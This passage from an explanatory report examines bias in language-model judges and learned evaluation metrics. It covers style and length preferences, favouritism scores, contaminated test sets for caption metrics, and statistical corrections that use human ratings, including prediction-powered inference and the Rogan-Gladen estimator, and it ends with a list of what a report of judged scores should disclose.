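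That improvement is partly a result of how the scale is defined. It measures distance from the average judge, and a weighted average of five judges will usually be closer to that than any one of them is. Agreement with people is a better test, and by that measure the panel did about as well as GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.564 on one set of captions, compared with 0.561 for GPT-4o, and 0.590 on another, compared with 0.615. The panel seems to have reduced favouritism without making the scores more accurate overall, and it requires running five models on every caption.

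### Changing the style and keeping the content

Controlled edits can reveal a preference even when every available judge shares it. The tester takes one answer, makes a second version that differs only in style, and has the judge compare the two. A fair judge should rate them equally.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges this way while comparing nine methods of reducing bias. The style pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. The length pairs compared an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the other. Zero means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer version.

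| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges, from three developers, strongly preferred markdown, so a panel of those four would have kept the bias. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be justified. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, though the gap is wide for most of the judges.

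Longer answers are often more complete, so the length results also needed a control. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the full version in at least 88% of these pairs, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing content.

A preference for markdown biases a ranking only if the ranked systems use different amounts of it. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but A uses markdown in 60% of its answers and B in 20%. If these choices are independent, only A uses it in 48% of comparisons and only B in 8%. A judge with Claude Sonnet 4's preference would give A a win rate of about 64%, counting ties as half a win. People who choose markdown over prose 57% of the time would give A about 53%.

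Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. A simple program can strip out markdown, and unlike a rewriting model, it adds no traits of its own. If A's lead then shrinks, formatting was contributing to it.

Changing the judge's instructions is a less reliable fix, because it can raise agreement with people without reducing style bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining that with a scoring guide and showing the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown rose to 0.73.

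Even the common practice of swapping the order of the answers can lower a judge's accuracy. None of the five judges showed much preference for either position when the two answers were identical. But on LLMBar, a test where one answer is clearly better, treating a verdict that changed after the swap as a tie lowered the accuracy of all five by 1.5 to 11.1 points. A tie is never correct on that test, so the rule discarded some correct verdicts.

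### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises advice on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. The advice is for teams to score the same output several times to see whether the judge is consistent, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use more than one judge.

Google recommends comparing the judge with experts using measures that correct for chance agreement. If 90% of the outputs in a test set are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time without detecting any errors. Its chance-corrected agreement, (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9), is zero.

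The advice on multiple judges has two parts. The first is to use a separate evaluator for each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. The second is to run at least two different models on the same output and look for disagreement. According to Lagonsin, Google says this can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. That is reasonable when one judge has started to behave differently from the other, but it won't work if both have the same fault, as the three developers' judges did with markdown. That risk is probably higher if both models come from one developer.

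### Which checks to run first

The cheapest checks need only a small sample, so it makes sense to run them before paying to regrade everything.

| Check, in order | Extra grading needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge again on the same outputs | A small sample | Random variation in the scores | Any stable bias |
| Style and length edits | About 100 comparisons for each kind of edit | The judge's response to that feature | Biases that the edits don't target |
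| Same formatting for every system | One full regrade | How much of a lead comes from formatting | Preferences for content or wording |
| A judge from a rival's developer | One full regrade | Bias that differs between the two judges | Which judge is wrong, and shared bias |
| Several judges scoring every system | One full regrade per judge | A judge that treats one system unlike the others do | Bias shared by all the judges |

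Even a full regrade may be affordable. Soumik's combination of step-by-step reasoning, a scoring guide and both answer orders cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, comparing ten systems in every pair on 500 prompts would cost about $23 with Gemini and $340 with Claude. Long documents and images would cost more.

Rerunning the first judge also gives a baseline for the later checks. If a lead moves by 2 points when the same judge regrades the same outputs, a 2-point change with a different judge isn't evidence of bias. If a language model wrote the checklist, as Gemini did for MDMR-Bench, the second judge's developer should also supply a new checklist. Otherwise the regrade tests only how the judges answer the questions, and any bias in the choice of questions stays in both rankings.

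## Correcting judged scores with human ratings, and what to report

If every available judge makes the same mistake, switching judges won't reveal it, but human ratings can. Having people rate a random sample of each system's outputs is enough to estimate how far the judge's scores are from theirs and to correct for the difference, though the sample often has to be larger than one would like. If a program or laboratory can measure the target directly, its results can replace the human ratings.

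### Agreement with people

Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure counts the judge's errors but not which system they favour. Suppose that people compare systems A and B on 1,000 prompts and prefer A on 470 and B on 530, and that two metrics judge the same pairs:

| | Agreement with people | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 470 | 530 |
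| Metric X | 90% | 570 | 430 |
| Metric Y | 70% | 470 | 530 |

Metric X gives the wrong winner because all 100 of its errors favour A. Metric Y makes 300 errors, but they are split evenly between A and its competitor, so they cancel out.

The Favi-Score, which von Däniken and colleagues introduced, measures this lean. A system's margin is its wins minus the other system's wins, and the score is the average change in that margin per error:

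Favi-Score = (margin according to the metric − margin according to people) / number of errors

Metric X gives A a margin of +140 instead of −60. That is a change of 200 over 100 errors, so its score is 2. Metric Y's score is 0. The score runs from −2 to 2 because reversing a verdict moves the margin by two wins, while turning a win into a tie moves it by one. A metric that scores 0 picks the same overall winner as people do, however often it is wrong about individual pairs.

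In one of the paper's examples, people prefer the first system 600 times and the second 300 times, and call 100 ties. The metric gives 470 wins to the first and 220 to the second, with 310 ties. It disagrees with people on 480 of the 1,000 pairs, but the first system's margin falls only from 300 to 250. The Favi-Score is −50/480, or about −0.10, which indicates a slight bias towards the second system.

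The score is an average per error, so it doesn't show how far the errors move the margin in total. A metric that makes three errors, all reversals in A's favour, also scores 2, but it moves the margin by only six wins. Readers also need the number of errors.

When von Däniken and colleagues applied the Favi-Score to chatbots, summaries and translations, they found some favouritism in every metric, though some of it in the smaller datasets could be due to chance. Across pairs of systems, the correlation between the Favi-Score and agreement on individual outputs was −0.01, so a metric's agreement rate gave practically no information about its favouritism. In one English-to-German comparison, people placed a human translation at the top with one other system, but COMET-22 ranked it far lower.

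### A captioning metric tested on its training data

The agreement figure can also be inflated, because metrics that learn from human ratings are tested on human ratings too, and the two sets may overlap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, checked for overlap in three collections of rated captions, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. They matched images by their pixels because file names had changed between collections.

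Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the samples in Polaris's test set, nearly always with identical ratings. If a metric was trained on Spica and tested on Polaris, most of the test ratings were therefore already in its training data.

To measure the effect, the researchers retrained a metric called Pearl with and without the duplicates. They scored each version by Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, which rises as a metric puts more pairs of captions in the same order as people do. Pearl scored 61.32 on Polaris's test set when trained with the duplicates and 57.61 when trained without them.

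Removing training data can weaken a metric even without memorisation, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the gain on different samples. It was about 6.5 points on duplicated samples but about one point on images that weren't in Pearl's training data. The advantage on duplicated samples also grew from 2.5 to 10.4 points as training continued, while scores on the other samples stayed level. When they removed a similar amount of comparable data but kept the duplicates, the gain on duplicated samples remained. This is strong evidence that Pearl had memorised ratings.

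The duplicates also changed Pearl's ranking on Polaris. It would have come first if trained with them, but it came 12th in a comparison of 33 metrics when trained without them. Another metric, DENEB, gained less than one point from its own duplicates, perhaps because its training set contained each duplicated caption once, while Pearl's contained each about six times. Since an overlap alone doesn't show how much a score is inflated, finding one is a reason to retrain the metric without the duplicates and check.

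The problem arises when later work compares these metrics across collections. Zhang and colleagues don't dispute the results in the papers that introduced the metrics, because each paper tested its own metric on almost entirely separate data.

They also found that most of the reported correlation came from an easy task. About a quarter of the samples in the recent test sets have the lowest possible human score, usually because the caption plainly doesn't belong to the image. Spotting these captions accounted for about 70% of the best metric's correlation on Polaris, and recent metrics were all nearly perfect at it. They differed much more at ordering the remaining captions, which is the ability needed to compare two good captioning systems.

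With the duplicates removed, general vision-language models used as judges ranked first on the three recent test sets. Zhang and colleagues caution that such judges may favour text from similar models, and that these benchmarks can't test for this bias. Even a fair, uncontaminated test of agreement doesn't show which systems a judge favours.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

The most direct remedy is to measure the judge's bias for each system on a random sample and remove it. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For each system, the judge scores a large number of outputs. People rate a smaller random sample, which the judge also scores. Then:

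corrected mean = judge's mean over the large set + average of (human rating − judge's score) over the rated sample

On average, the judge's mean score equals the system's true mean plus the judge's bias, and the mean of human rating minus judge score equals that bias with its sign reversed. Adding the two cancels the bias, whatever its size or cause. This correction mainly requires that the human-rated sample be random. If people rate only short answers, they measure only the judge's bias on short answers. MintAdjust, the correction for tuned translation metrics, needs no human ratings but depends on other metrics that may be biased too.

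In the earlier example, the judge gave A 75 and B 72, although their true scores were 70 and 72. On a large enough rated sample, human ratings average 5 points below the judge's scores for A and match them for B. The last column shows what happens if testers combine the two samples and apply a single correction of −2.5 to both systems:

| System | Judge's mean | Human minus judge | Corrected separately | Corrected with −2.5 |
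|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | −5 | 70 | 72.5 |
| B | 72 | 0 | 72 | 69.5 |

Correcting each system separately restores the right order. The pooled correction gets the average level right but still leaves A ahead by 3 points. A correction estimated on last year's systems has the same weakness when testers apply it to a new system.

### How many ratings it takes

The corrected mean has random error from both of its parts. If the rated outputs are separate from the large set, the variance is:

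variance = (variance of judge's scores) / N + (variance of human-minus-judge differences) / n

N is the number of outputs in the large set, and n is the number that people rate. If two systems are sampled independently, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the variances of the two scores.

Suppose each system has 2,000 judge scores and 100 human ratings. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 15, each corrected mean has a variance of 400/2,000 + 225/100 = 2.45. The gap between two systems' corrected means then has a variance of 4.9 and a standard error of 2.2 points.

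| Ratings per system | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval around a gap of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.21 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | −3.8 to −0.2 |

With 100 human ratings per system, the correction removes the bias, but the interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which system is better. With 1,000 per system, the interval barely excludes zero. Both intervals assume that the estimated gap is exactly −2. The estimate will vary from study to study, so a study with 1,000 ratings per system would have only about a 58% chance of finding a significant difference.

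Judging more outputs would barely reduce the smaller study's uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the human sample. With 100 human ratings, the standard error would be 2.1 points even if the number of judged outputs were unlimited.

### Giving the judge less weight

The plain correction can give a noisier estimate than averaging the human ratings alone. If human ratings also have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 1,000 ratings has a variance of 0.4, slightly less than the corrected mean's 0.425.

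The solution is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight, λ:

corrected mean = λ × judge's mean + average of (human rating − λ × judge's score)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human ratings. The bias still cancels out at any fixed weight. The variance is lowest at:

λ = covariance of human and judge scores / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge's scores]

The covariance measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together, and in this example it is 287.5. With 1,000 ratings and 2,000 judged outputs, the best weight is 287.5 / (1.5 × 400), or about 0.48. That narrows the interval for the gap to between −3.4 and −0.6. The weight also changes how many ratings each system needs before an interval around a 2-point gap excludes zero:

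| Method | Ratings needed per system |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | about 770 |
| Judge with full weight | about 700 |
| Judge with the best weight | about 445 |

With the best weight, the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed here by about 42%, so people still have to do most of the rating.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapted the method to comparisons of translation systems and tested it on six WMT datasets with human ratings. They repeatedly drew small samples and checked how often the 95% interval contained the gap between systems in the full data. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow but contained that gap only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human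 ratings alone.

Very small samples are risky even with the correction, because testers estimate both the weight and the variance from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 ratings and no true difference, the standard test reported a difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences and recalculates the result. Its false positive rate stayed close to 5%.

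They also recommend rating both systems on the same inputs. A hard passage tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the noise. Using different inputs raised the variance of the corrected gap by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

When a judge only passes or fails outputs, testers can correct the pass rate using the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails). The observed pass rate combines good outputs passed correctly and bad ones passed by mistake:

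observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity passed 58.55% of the old version's outputs. The correction gives (0.5855 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 63%, the old version's true pass rate.

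The judge recognised only 87% of the new version's good outputs and passed 58.3% of its outputs overall. The formula gives the correct share of good outputs, 65%, when testers use the judge's sensitivity on the new version, but 62.7% when they use its sensitivity on the old one, so the better version still appears slightly worse. The formula allows the share of good outputs to vary between systems but assumes the judge's error rates stay the same, and a biased judge's error rates often vary too. Measuring them once and reusing them for every system can therefore give wrong results.

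*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and includes a version for judges whose accuracy varies by type of output. It warns that evaluation can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly across the test set.

Estimating the rates separately for each system takes many ratings. If people rate 100 of the new version's outputs, about 65 will be good. The sensitivity estimate then has a standard error of about 4 points, more than the 3-point drop that caused the reversal. The formula also magnifies errors when the judge is poor, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both are 60%, the divisor is 0.2, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 5-point error in the result.

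The prediction-powered method also works for pass/fail scores. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the human rating minus the judge's rating is −1, 0 or 1. Adding the average of these differences to the judge's pass rate corrects it, so testers don't have to estimate the two error rates separately.

### How much human work a metric saves

For a comparison on shared inputs with many more judged outputs than rated ones, the fraction of human ratings saved is approximately:

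saving = (correlation between human and metric score differences)²

The differences are between two systems' scores on the same input. A correlation of 0.4 therefore saves only 16% of the ratings.

Gao and colleagues calculated this saving for 25 to 35 metrics on each of their six datasets. The best metric saved between 9% and 19%, while BLEU, the old word-matching formula, saved between 0.3% and 4.3%. A 19% saving would reduce 1,000 human ratings to about 810.

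These savings are small even though the metrics usually rank translation systems well. On Japanese-to-English translation, the metric whose average scores correlated best with people's (0.987) saved only 5.6% of the ratings. A metric can rank systems roughly correctly and still give little information about which of two translations of a particular sentence is better. On all six datasets, metrics correlated less well with the difference between two systems' ratings than with either system's ratings alone.

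The calculation also ignores the sign of the correlation. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher would save as much as one that consistently scores the better translation higher, because the human sample shows which way to adjust. A large saving therefore shows that a metric is useful alongside human ratings, but doesn't show that it can be trusted without them.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

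Better judges could save more labels. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half.

A small example shows why the saving is limited. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. If all of the judge's mistakes are correct answers marked wrong, it fails 20% of the answers, and half of those are actually correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so it can save at most 44%. If half of its mistakes are instead wrong answers marked correct, the squared correlation falls to about 0.20. A judge that passes every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it saves nothing.

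The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were smaller than the limit allows. A judge can save more if it is much more accurate than the model or has access to something the model lacks, such as an answer key.

For most close comparisons, then, a judge can reduce the need for human ratings but not remove it. Testers can collect fewer ratings by focusing on the leading systems, as WMT did in 2025, but they risk excluding a good system.

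### Human raters are biased too

Correcting a judge with human ratings replaces its biases with the raters'. The corrected score estimates the average score those raters would have given if they had rated everything. If they prefer long answers, or mark down a Serbian translation for using the Latin alphabet, the corrected score reflects that bias.

Disagreement between raters is a less serious problem than bias, because more ratings reduce its effect. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess language models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, but still calls human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended tasks.

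Noisy ratings can also make a judge look better than people. On two of Zhang and colleagues' caption test sets, three judges predicted individual human ratings better than a comparison score based on other people's ratings did. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single rating is a noisy estimate of average opinion, so a judge that tracks the average can predict that rating better than another person can. This doesn't show that the judge evaluates captions better than people do, or that it is unbiased between systems.

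Like a judge's biases, raters' biases change a ranking only if they favour one system over another. Testers can make this less likely by hiding which system produced each output and randomising the order in which outputs appear. They can also have a second group rate the same sample. Von Däniken and colleagues note that the Favi-Score can compare two sets of human ratings, so testers could check whether one group favours a system more than the other group does. If the two groups rank the systems in opposite orders, the ranking depends on who does the rating, and a report should give both results.

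Neither check would detect a bias that all the raters share. Tuning can also inflate human ratings, because developers train models on human preferences. It is therefore better to use answer keys, software tests or laboratory results wherever they exist. But these limits of human ratings do little to justify relying on an uncorrected judge, which may have learned the same preferences and added biases of its own.

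### What to disclose

A reader can't estimate differential bias from a table of scores alone. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of how agents and judges fail, is a good example of disclosing weaknesses. It states that every agent and judge came from one model family, and that only 15 of its 54 sets of code-quality labels came from human experts. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly with a model's labels.

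A report of judged scores should give:

- The judge's exact name and version, and the date of the run. Companies update and withdraw hosted models, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues tested only judges with open weights.
- The full prompt, including any scoring guide or reference answers, the order in which the judge saw the answers, and the treatment of ties.
- The judge's relation to each ranked system, including a shared developer, base model or training data. "Unknown" is a useful answer.
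- Any use of the judge, or a related evaluator, to train a system, filter its data or choose among its outputs.
- A second judge's scores for every system, preferably from a different developer.
- The number of outputs that people rated for each system, how testers chose them, who the raters were and whether a model supplied any of the labels. The average human-minus-judge difference should appear separately for each system.
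- A confidence interval for each important gap, calculated after the correction.
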